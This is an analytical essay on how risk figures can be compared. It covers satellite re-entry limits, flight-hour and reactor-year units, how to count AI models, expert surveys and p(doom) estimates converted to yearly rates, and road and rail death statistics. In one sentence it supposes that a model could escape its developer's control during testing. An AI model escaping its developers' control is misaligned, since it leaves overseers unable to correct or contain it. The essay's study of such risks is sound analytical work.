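The total can grow much faster with satellites, because companies now launch them by the thousand. Under US government guidelines since 2001, a spacecraft's fall back to Earth should have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a casualty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, applied this limit to each spacecraft separately. The FAA's *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) pointed out that this method "does not account for cumulative risk".

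The Aerospace Corporation, a research group, estimated for the FAA that objects falling from orbit in 2021 would cause 0.072 expected casualties in total, or a 7% chance that someone would be seriously hurt or killed. Its forecast for 2035 was 0.61 a year, assuming that 12 planned satellite constellations go ahead and that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites reaches the ground. If each accident hurts one person, the hazard-rate formula gives a 46% chance of at least one casualty a year. About 6,100 falling satellites a year could produce the 0.61 total even if each stayed within the limit.

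SpaceX rejected the forecast as "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate", according to The Week's *Yes, satellites could fall from the sky*, and maintains that its satellites burn up completely. Starlink accounts for more than 85% of the predicted risk, and the FAA agreed that the increase over today's risk will be minimal if SpaceX is right. The dispute is about how dangerous each satellite is, and even a small risk per satellite has to be multiplied by the number that fall to get the total risk.

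Ailor (2020) noted that nobody had yet discussed a yearly risk limit for large satellite constellations. When the FCC later asked whether it should regulate a constellation's total risk, companies that operated or might operate large constellations preferred to assess each satellite, while other commenters preferred the total. Governments may well split the same way over AI, because a country whose companies release dozens of models has a reason to favour a per-model figure, while a country that releases none has a reason to favour the yearly total.

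A yearly limit is also hard to divide up. The FAA asked whether operators should get shares first come, first served, or whether everyone who applies in a given year should get an equal share. It also asked whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it is expected to fall, which may be very uncertain. An AI regulator with a yearly limit would have to decide whether a company that releases a model in January can use up the whole allowance before its competitors finish their models in June.

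These difficulties are reasons to keep a limit per unit, but they don't prevent anyone from calculating the total. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends that its members keep each spacecraft's risk below 1 in 10,000 and also evaluate the yearly risk of the whole system.

There may soon be many more satellites. The FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules in July 2026 (DLA Piper, *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process*, 2026), and an FCC statement on the vote refers to companies operating "hundreds of thousands of satellites", among other spacecraft. If 20,000 satellites fell each year and each only just met the 1-in-10,000 limit, the expected number of casualties would be two a year.

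### Flight-hours and reactor-years

Even industries with long safety records use units that are hard to compare. American aircraft designers must keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a billion per flight-hour. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the American limit for serious damage to a reactor core as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The aviation limit looks 100,000 times stricter if the units are ignored.

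Most of that gap comes from the units. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have a yearly risk of 3 in a million at the aviation limit. But that limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, and regulators assumed about 100 types per aircraft when they derived it. The total yearly risk would then be about 3 in 10,000 per aircraft, three times the reactor limit. The converted figures still measure different harms, because a crash can kill everyone on board while a reactor core can melt without killing anyone. Countries also don't all define reactor accidents the same way.

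Aviation and nuclear power each use a unit of risk that fits the source of danger. Aircraft are mainly at risk of crashing when they fly, so hours in the air are a sensible measure of exposure. A reactor runs for most of the year and contains dangerous material even when it is off, so its risk is measured per year. Risk per reactor per year still doesn't account for the number of reactors. If 100 reactors were each at the American limit, they would together have about a 1% chance of core damage each year.

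The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, uses two units because engineers use the systems in two ways. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the limits for the standard's strictest level. A device needed at most once a year may fail 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed, while a device in continuous use may fail dangerously with a probability of 1 in 100 million per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the hourly limit comes to about 1 in 11,400 a year. For a device needed once a year, the two limits are therefore almost the same, even though the listed figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

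The closest AI equivalent to a flight-hour would be one request to a model, but a per-request figure could make a very dangerous model seem harmless. If a model answered a billion requests a day and each had a 1-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly probability would be about 31%. A per-request figure would also describe attacks poorly, because someone who builds a weapon with a model's help might send thousands of related requests over several months, and these are not independent chances of catastrophe. For a model with open weights, nobody could count the requests.

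### Models that are hard to count

AI models are often harder to count than satellites or flight-hours. A developer might train one model, release four updates and let customers make 2,000 fine-tuned versions by training it further on their own examples. That could count as one model, five models or 2,005. If each had an independent 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.1%, 0.5% or about 87%. The last figure is far too high because the fine-tuned versions share nearly all their abilities and weaknesses, so their risks aren't independent. Counting everything as one model can also be wrong, since an update may add a dangerous ability and fine-tuning may remove a safeguard.

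California and the EU draw this line in different places. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to report on each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of an old one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat everything a company develops from the same large initial training run as one model. An outsider who modifies that model usually becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If officials used these rules to count models for a risk estimate, the five releases in the example could count as five models in California and one in Europe.

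Rocket engineers have a milder version of this problem. The FAA notes that the standard methods treat launches like repeated tosses of the same coin, although engineers improve rockets between flights, particularly after a failure. AI developers change their models more often, and an estimate made before an update may not apply afterward.

It can be as hard to say when exposure to a model ends as when it begins. Exposure ends when a company withdraws the model from its servers, provided nobody has stolen a copy, but copies of an open-weight model can circulate for decades. The same risk per model per year can therefore produce different totals for a country. Suppose a country's companies release one model a year, and each model has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year while people can use it. If the companies withdraw every model after a year, the country's risk stays at 0.1% a year, or about 1%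 over a decade. If all the models have open weights and stay equally dangerous, ten are in circulation by the tenth year, when the yearly risk is about 1%, and the ten-year total is about 5.4%.

The danger from a model will probably change as it ages. Attackers will tend to switch to newer models, and defenders will learn what the old one can do, but people may also find better ways to remove its safeguards or combine it with new tools. Nobody knows when the danger from an open model ends, so a per-model estimate of its risk has to include a cutoff date. Two countries that choose different dates will get different figures for the same model.

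Harm may also appear years after a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period could suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but they point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would fall outside it. If a model has a 1% risk over its lifetime and only a tenth of that falls in the first year, a 12-month estimate would be 0.1%. Officials who count by year also have to choose between the year of release and the year of the harm, as the FAA did with satellites. Counting by year of release shows which decisions created the danger, but hospitals and emergency services need counts by year of harm to know when to prepare.

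Finally, some of the risk comes before release. A model can escape its developer's control during testing, or a spy can steal it. An estimate that starts at release leaves out these risks, and it leaves out unreleased models altogether. The FAA's launch rules have a similar gap. ACTA complained that the separate limits for launch and re-entry ignore a vehicle that reaches orbit, breaks down and eventually falls by itself. The FAA agreed that it doesn't regulate this risk, because the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. A per-model estimate for AI could avoid such a gap by starting with training and including internal use.

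### AI thresholds without a unit

Some published AI risk thresholds have no clear unit. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should have to prove to regulators that they keep major risks below set limits. Their example limit is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, and the same for cyberattacks, widespread loss of control and other major threats to national security. The limit applies to a developer's "development and deployment practices", which usefully includes danger before release. But it has no time period, and it's unclear whether a developer gets one allowance in total or a new one for each model.

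The choice of reading makes a large difference. Suppose ten developers each release five models a year for ten years, all exactly at the limit, with independent risks:

| Reading of "1 in 100,000" | Number of units | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Per model | 500 | 0.5% |
| Per developer per year | 100 | 0.1% |
| Per developer for the whole decade | 10 | 0.01% |

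A limit per developer would also let a company double its allowance by splitting into two firms.

The limits for different kinds of risk also add up. Wasil and colleagues list eight categories, with limits from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The highest limits apply to economic shocks and concentration of power. If the categories don't overlap, a developer that only just met all eight limits would have a total risk of about 0.22%, or 1 in 450. Koessler and colleagues say that, in general, a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios, because those scenarios make up a smaller part of the total risk.

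Wasil and colleagues call their categories and numbers illustrative, so it would be unfair to treat them as a finished proposal. Their paper also shows how leaving out a number's unit can change its meaning. The main text says that American nuclear plants must keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1%, which sounds like a probability of 1 in 1,000. A footnote explains that the limit is 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face, a far smaller number.

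Koessler and colleagues also give no time period in their example of a company that deploys a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will use the system to acquire a biological weapon. The unit is one deployed system. If the 0.01% applies to each year, ten years of use would bring the total to about 0.1%, but if it applies to the system's whole life, the total remains 0.01%.

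## How far apart can two identical figures be?

Together, differences in the unit and in the size of the loss can reverse a ranking. Suppose states A and B each report a risk that their newspapers print as "1%". State A's figure is the risk per model that a single incident kills more than 50 people, and its companies release six models a year. State B's figure is the risk, over ten years and for all its models together, that a single incident kills more than a million.

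### A ranking that reverses

If the risks from A's models are independent, A's total risk is about 5.9% a year (1 − 0.99^6) and about 45% over ten years (1 − 0.99^60). B's ten-year risk is 1%, so A now looks about 45 times riskier.

But A's 45% refers to a much smaller disaster. A 45% chance of at least one incident corresponds to about 0.6 expected incidents over the decade. Under a power law, raising the threshold from 50 deaths to a million divides the expected number by 141 if the tail exponent a is 0.5, and by 20,000 if a = 1.

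| Comparison | State A | State B | Riskier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1% | 1% | Neither |
| Both over ten years, thresholds unchanged | 45% | 1% | A, by 45 times |
| Both over ten years and at a million deaths, a = 0.5 | 0.43% | 1% | B, by more than twice |
| Both over ten years and at a million deaths, a = 1 | 0.003% | 1% | B, by about 330 times |

The last two rows depend on several assumptions:

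- A's companies release 60 models in the decade, each with the same 1% risk.
- Any disaster that a model causes happens within the decade, and no model causes more than one.
- A's models are independent of one another.
- A single power law describes A's risk all the way from 50 deaths to a million.
- B's figure already covers all its models.
- Both states count the same causes and victims, start on the same date and take the same safeguards into account.

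The reversal comes from the power law. Sixty models can raise A's risk at most 60-fold, so B is riskier at a million deaths if raising the threshold divides A's risk by more than 60. That happens when the exponent a is above about 0.41. The exponents for terrorism are well above this, and the exponent for wars is slightly above it, at about 0.53.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a = 0.5.

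| Change | A's ten-year risk at a million deaths | Riskier state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43% | B |
| All A's models fail together | 0.007% | B |
| A releases 12 models a year | 0.85% | B |
| A releases 20 models a year | 1.4% | A |
| The exponent is 0.4 | 1.1% | A |
| Of each model's 1% risk, 0.02 points are a loss of control that kills everyone | 1.6% | A |

Independence accounts for most of A's 45%, but it can't explain why B is riskier, since A's risk is even lower without it. I would worry most about the last row, because A's officials could easily overlook a 0.02% chance per model, and that is enough to make A the riskier state again.

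If B's risk also followed a power law with a = 1, converting its figure down to 50 deaths would imply about 20 incidents a year with more than 50 deaths each. B's government would surely have reported incidents that frequent. B's 1% more likely describes something close to all-or-nothing, such as a loss of control that nobody can stop, in which case B's risk is also about 1% at 50 deaths.

The two countries' curves then cross, so which country is riskier depends on the death threshold chosen. With a = 0.5, A is riskier for any threshold up to about 180,000 deaths, and B is riskier above that. With a = 1, the curves cross at about 3,000 deaths.

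### What 272 experts estimated

Published estimates of AI risk are at least as hard to compare. The largest recent set comes from a Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and about four-fifths completed all three rounds.

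The experts answered twice for the five years to September 2030, once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of at least 10% of reaching the survey's "catastrophic" level (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic measures, both probabilities fell to 12%, and five risks remained above 10%.

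Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across that level. The estimate for false information is 12.8%, with an interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so even with the scale unchanged, it is uncertain whether this risk is above 10%.

The gap in the scale between $10 billion and $100 billion shows how such a change can happen. "Catastrophic" first started at $10 billion. Six experts tested the survey by thinking aloud as they answered, and found that threshold too low, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the next level down ending at $10 billion, because adding a level to fill the gap would have made the survey more tiring.

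Suppose an expert sees an 8% chance of losses above $100 billion and a 15% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Her probability of catastrophe is 8% if she rounds the smaller losses down and 23% if she rounds them up. We can't tell how often experts faced this choice, but it could easily change the estimate by more than the confidence interval suggests.

The scale also doesn't specify whether a loss must come from one incident. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the losses from discriminatory AI decisions below $20 billion a year. If yearly losses accumulate, $20 billion a year would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in five years.

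Harm can also reach the top level with few or no deaths. The scale's example of catastrophic infrastructure damage is "multiple countries without power". Most of Spain and Portugal lost power for hours in April 2025. If AI had caused that blackout, an expert who read the example literally could have called it a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues accept that the same level may not be equally severe across kinds of harm, but they felt they needed one scale for 24 very different risks and used the best they could find.

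The panel may also have been more worried than most experts, because its members rated risks in their own specialities and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both could cause bias, but say the results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus forecast of an AI disaster with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is 1,000 times lower than theirs and its money threshold is twice as high, so agreement between the two forecasts would only weakly support the panel's estimates.

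### Why the 24 probabilities can't be added

Adding the 24 risks together does not give a valid probability of catastrophe, because 18 risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more total at least 210%. The formula for independent risks seems to solve this. With 18 risks at exactly 10% and six at exactly 5%, it gives an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030.

That 89% isn't the experts' own estimate either. Saeri and colleagues never asked the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

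The categories also overlap. If an AI helps someone make a biological weapon that causes a pandemic, the pandemic belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If a company released that AI too early because it was racing its competitors, and regulators failed to stop it, the pandemic could also count under "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", and so contribute to four of the 24 probabilities.

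A third obstacle is that different people rated different risks. Only 34 experts were qualified to rate environmental harm, while 163 could rate a lack of transparency. If one person had given all 24 answers, their total would have to lie between 21.5% (the highest single probability) and 100%. Even this wide range doesn't strictly apply to averages from different groups.

A survey can avoid the problem by asking for the total. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, did this for all global catastrophes. Its superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters sum to 0.47%. Medians don't have to add up, and the total may include causes that nobody listed, but adding the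 separate figures would have given about half the forecasters' own total.

### The tournament's 3%

Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in this tournament gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century. That was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the forecasts for three dates. The write-up defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

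| Harm from AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

These forecasts can be used to check the assumption of a constant hazard rate, because the same groups answered for three dates. The tournament ended in October 2022, about 78 years before the end of 2100. At a constant rate, the experts' 3% risk over that period is about 0.039% a year, or about 0.3% by the end of 2030. Their actual answer for 2030 was 0.02%, roughly 16 times lower. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 2030 figure nearly 400 times higher than their actual answer.

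Calculating the rate for each period separately shows what the forecasters expected instead:

| Implied extinction rate per year | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |

The experts put the most dangerous years between 2031 and 2050. The superforecasters thought the danger would keep rising after that. Neither group expected the risk to stay constant, so a yearly average of their century-long forecasts misrepresents both.

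The tournament also provides a rough tail exponent for AI that doesn't mix different surveys. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as the smallest event that the tournament counted as a catastrophe. The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about a quarter as likely as catastrophe, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. The superforecasters' exponent is about 0.75. For the period to 2030, the exponents are about 1.2 for the experts and about 2 for the superforecasters. The same people thus expected a much heavier tail over the longer period for the same two harms, so States A and B could not safely use one exponent for both a yearly figure and a figure for the century.

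An older survey, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, suggests an even flatter tail. Hadshar lists its estimates as 5% for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and also 5% for human extinction. Respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

### What Geoffrey Hinton means by 10%

The most quoted figure probably comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024), an Indonesian news report. If the annual risk is constant, that is 0.35% to 0.74% a year.

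In September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton about a chance of more than 10% that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. Ten per cent over ten years is about 1.1% a year, three times the rate for 10% over 30 years. A headline comparing "10% to 20%" with "10%" would make Hinton seem less worried than before.

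Hinton had in fact become more worried about timing. In the same interview, he said he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a commentary from the same month, still cites his older figure of 10% to 20% over 30 years. In an October interview with the Guardian, he again gave 10% to 20%, but for "the coming decades", according to a summary in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

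Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said people wouldn't get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

Huang is right that nobody measured the 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton himself told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But he also said it would be very foolish to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. We can therefore infer from his figure that he thinks the danger is large, but anyone who converts it to a yearly rate with two significant figures reads much more into it than he intended.

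The interviewer also supplied the 10% and the decade. A question's wording can greatly affect the answer. A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* highlights a survey of the public in the tournament report, in which estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller for the tournament's participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds that alternative wordings produce substantially different results in expert surveys.

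### Newer estimates, with and without dates

People in the AI industry call such figures p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term may go back to a Boston programmer in 2009, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, which mentions recent figures of 0.1%, 10% and 100%.

Newspapers gave Evan Hubinger's estimate with different time periods. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his original wording, that he personally thought the chance was "&gt;10% within the next decade". Shendruk objects that the figure sounds scientific although no data support it. Her article then restates it as more than 10% "by 2030". If that means the end of 2030, the implied yearly rate rises from about 1.1% to 2.4%.

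Other estimates are much higher. Nate Soares, who joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on AI alignment, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left, according to an interview reported in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

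According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a more carefully defined event: human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Given this same definition, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.

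Many well-known estimates can't be converted to a yearly rate because they have no time horizon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Klainerman cites a statement by Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that puts the risk of extinction at about 50% and also gives no period. Amodei's 25% implies about 5.8% a year if it covers five years, but about 0.4% a year if it covers 75.

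The best-known survey of AI researchers has the same gap. In 2023 it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 respondents to this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question, the median was about 50%. They attribute the difference to factors including who chose to attend, the addition of the word "unimpeded", the answer format and more than two years of AI progress.

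### A common unit without a ranking

The table converts the estimates that have a time horizon into constant yearly hazard rates.

| Estimate | Harm | Probability and period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% by 2100 | 0.039% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% by 2100 | 0.16% |
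| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 10–20% over 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | All humans killed | 10% over ten years | 1.1% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | All humans killed | More than 10% over ten years | More than 1.1% |
| Chalmers professors, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 60–80% before 2050 | 4–7% |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | More than a million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent | 21.5% over five years | 4.8% |
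| Soares, 2026 | Humanity gone | More than 50% over ten years | More than 6.9% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | 70% over three years | 40% |

The highest yearly rate is about 8,000 times the lowest. (A hazard rate of 40% a year means a 33% chance in the first year.) Converting to a common unit also widened some of the gaps. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is seven times the tournament experts' 3%, but its yearly rate is more than 120 times theirs.

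The Delphi panel's 4.8% and Hinton's 1.1% refer to different events, so they don't show that the panel was more pessimistic than Hinton. The panel's figure covers only one of its 24 categories and includes financial disasters that kill nobody, while Hinton's refers to AI killing everyone, by any means.

The estimates also depend on different assumptions about government action and technology. Williams assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and the Delphi panel assumed no additional measures when it estimated 21.5%. With pragmatic measures, the panel's yearly rate for dangerous capabilities falls from 4.8% to about 2.6%. Hadshar reports that among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070.

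Even the choice between mean and median can change how estimates rank. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament reports medians. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

The estimates were also made at different times. The tournament's forecasters last updated their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, and they might answer differently today because later progress surprised them. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

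The only fair comparison in the table is between the tournament's two groups on extinction. They answered the same question at the same time, with the same definition and deadline, so the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38% is a disagreement about the danger itself. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The groups' short-term forecasts don't show which is right either. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers so far, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between a forecaster's accuracy and their view of long-term risk.

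## How have governments made risk figures comparable in other fields?

The forecasting tournament's two groups answered the same question, so their forecasts can be compared directly. Governments have made figures for road deaths almost as comparable, and figures for railway accidents partly comparable. Nuclear regulators publish frequencies that look alike but often refer to different accidents, and national risk registers differ even in how many deaths they require for the top category.

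### Road deaths and the 30-day rule

Until 2009, if a driver died in hospital three days after a crash, Portuguese police would have recorded her as injured, while Sweden would have counted her as a road death.

An international rule now settles such cases. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, a road death is a death, other than a suicide, that results within 30 days from a crash on a public road involving at least one moving vehicle. UNDRR's *Road Traffic Accident*, a glossary entry from the UN's disaster risk office, also leaves out terrorist acts, so its wording would exclude the 86 people a lorry driver murdered in Nice in 2016. Hansard's *Road accident fatalities* records a British minister telling parliament in 1995 that the 30-day limit came from the 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic.

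The 30-day limit for counting road deaths has no medical significance. A longer limit would include a few more deaths but delay the statistics, and a much shorter one would miss many people who die in hospital. According to *PIN Flash 35*, a European Transport Safety Council report, more than half of those killed die at the crash site.

Statisticians could still compare countries with a limit shorter than 30 days by multiplying their counts by a correction factor. The usual factor was about 1.3 for a 24-hour count, but only about 1.06 to 1.09 for a count that stopped after about a week. The correction would raise a country's 1,000 deaths within 24 hours to 1,300, moving it above a neighbour with 1,200 deaths within 30 days. *SUNflower+6* (2005), a comparison of road safety in southern Europe, relied on national factors for Greece, Portugal and Spain, where the police data covered only deaths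 within 24 hours.

These factors could be wrong. Portugal multiplied its 24-hour count by 1.14, so the 737 deaths police recorded in 2009 became 840 in European statistics. In 2010 it began following victims for the full 30 days and found 937 deaths. The 24-hour count was almost unchanged at 741, so the right factor was about 1.26. Portugal's reported deaths therefore rose by almost 12% in a year, mainly because the old factor had been too low.

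People also forget what the old definitions were. SWOV writes that Spain and Portugal counted only deaths at the scene, whereas *SUNflower+6* describes a 24-hour limit. SWOV also writes that France used a seven-day limit until 2015, but France adopted the 30-day rule in 2005 and its previous limit was six days. Converting an old figure requires knowing which rule applied, so governments should publish the definition with each figure.

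Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, now calls correction factors increasingly unnecessary because all the countries that supply its data apply the 30-day rule. The rule gives those countries the same time limit, but it doesn't resolve other differences in how road deaths are counted. The United States and Canada still record only crashes that involve a motor vehicle, so they leave out a cyclist who dies after hitting another cyclist. In the EuroMed region, around the Mediterranean, WHO (2019) found gaps of between 13% and 207% between the road deaths that countries reported and its own estimates. Different definitions are one cause, since police apply the 30-day limit but death certificates have no time limit.

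A country can also look worse because it counts more carefully. SWOV cites an estimate that 1% to 2% of road deaths in the EU go unregistered. In the Netherlands, which uses an unusually thorough method to find missing cases, the police fail to register about 15%. Cycling may explain part of the difference, since the Dutch cycle a lot and many of the missing victims are cyclists who fell without hitting anyone. But SWOV also raises the possibility that other countries don't know how many deaths they miss.

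Serious road injuries remain hard to compare across countries. In 2013 the European Commission defined a serious injury as level 3 or higher on a medical scale, but the Netherlands still starts at level 2. SWOV estimates that Dutch police register about 30% of serious road injuries, compared with about 70% across Europe. A catastrophe threshold that counts serious injuries as well as deaths, like California's, would have the same problem.

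### A serious injury as a tenth of a death

European railways use the 30-day rule too (European Union Agency for Railways, *Killed person in a rail injury accident*). UIC (2025), the international railway association, counts an injury as serious if the person spends more than 24 hours in hospital. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* combines deaths and serious injuries into one number by counting each serious injury as 0.1 deaths. An accident with three deaths and 20 serious injuries therefore scores 5.

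Only "significant" accidents count toward the total. *Common Safety Indicators*, an annex to EU rail safety law, defines an accident as significant if a rail vehicle was moving and the accident killed or seriously injured at least one person, did at least €150,000 of damage, or stopped trains on a main line for at least six hours.

A large network will have more accidents than a small one, so regulators divide the weighted total by train-kilometres, the total distance trains travel. The Commission also allows a second unit for passengers, the passenger-kilometre. A train that carries 500 people for one kilometre adds one train-kilometre and 500 passenger-kilometres, so a country with crowded trains looks safer by the second measure than by the first.

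Britain's rank for rail safety in Europe depends on the unit used and the people counted. *Common Safety Indicators* (2026), published by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, ranks Britain ninth for passenger safety per passenger train-kilometre between 2020 and 2024, and 12th per passenger-kilometre. Britain ranks first for the whole of society, which adds staff, trespassers and people at level crossings, but 19th for "others", people who fit none of the named groups. The regulator also notes that a table in the British regulations lists the wrong units for two of the measures in one column and the correct units in the next.

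The Commission also wanted a ceiling for each country, called a national reference value. The European Railway Agency calculated it from the country's own record in five steps:

1. Work out the weighted deaths per train-kilometre for each year.
2. Take the average of these yearly figures.
3. Find how far each year is from the average. If the gap is less than 1% of the average, treat it as 1%.
4. Give each year a weight of one divided by its gap.
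5. Use these weights to calculate a new average.

In symbols, where OBSᵢ is the figure for year i and AV is the simple average:

NRV = Σ(Wᵢ × OBSᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, with Wᵢ = 1 / |OBSᵢ − AV|

Suppose a country's figures for four years are 10, 12, 11 and 27. The simple average is 15. Each year's weight is one divided by its distance from that average, so the weights are 1/5, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12, and the reference value is about 12.7. The bad year gets about 10% of the total weight instead of 25%, which stops one unlucky year from giving the country a generous ceiling for years to come.

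Each year regulators compare a country's latest figure, and a moving average that uses the same weights, with its reference value. The country passes if either one is at or below the reference value, or if the moving average is no more than 20% above it. Otherwise, officials remove the single worst accident from the calculation, provided it was worse than any accident in the data behind the reference value. If the country still fails, they check whether it has failed recently and whether accidents have become more frequent. At worst, the country has to explain its results to the Commission and may have to submit a plan for improvement.

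Britain, which kept the system after leaving the EU, passed for 2024 partly because of these allowances. Its passenger figure per passenger-kilometre was too high both for the year and on average, but a country needs to pass on only one of the two passenger units, and Britain passed on the other. The average for "others" was 7.83 per billion train-kilometres, above the reference value of 7.00 but within the 20% margin.

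These rules made countries measure safety in the same way but did not require them to be equally safe. The EU also has a common safety target for each group of people, set at the highest national reference value or ten times the European average, whichever is lower. For society as a whole, the target is about 22 times Britain's reference value. The Commission's first aim was to stop any country's railways from becoming more dangerous, and comparing each country with its own past serves that aim well.

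The method works badly for rare disasters. In February 2023 a train crash in Greece killed 57 people. It raised Greece's five-year passenger figure so much that the British regulator drew its chart twice, once without Greece, so that readers could see the differences between the other countries. Under the rule for unprecedented accidents, officials might well have excluded the crash before judging whether Greek railways had become less safe. That is reasonable if the crash was bad luck, but a government that treated AI the same way would leave a catastrophe out of its risk figures.

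The formula would fail even earlier for AI. If more than two years in a country's record have no deaths or serious injuries, the Agency picks a value after consulting the country instead of calculating one. Every country's record would so far show zero AI catastrophes in every year, so every reference value would have to be negotiated.

### Similar frequencies for different nuclear accidents

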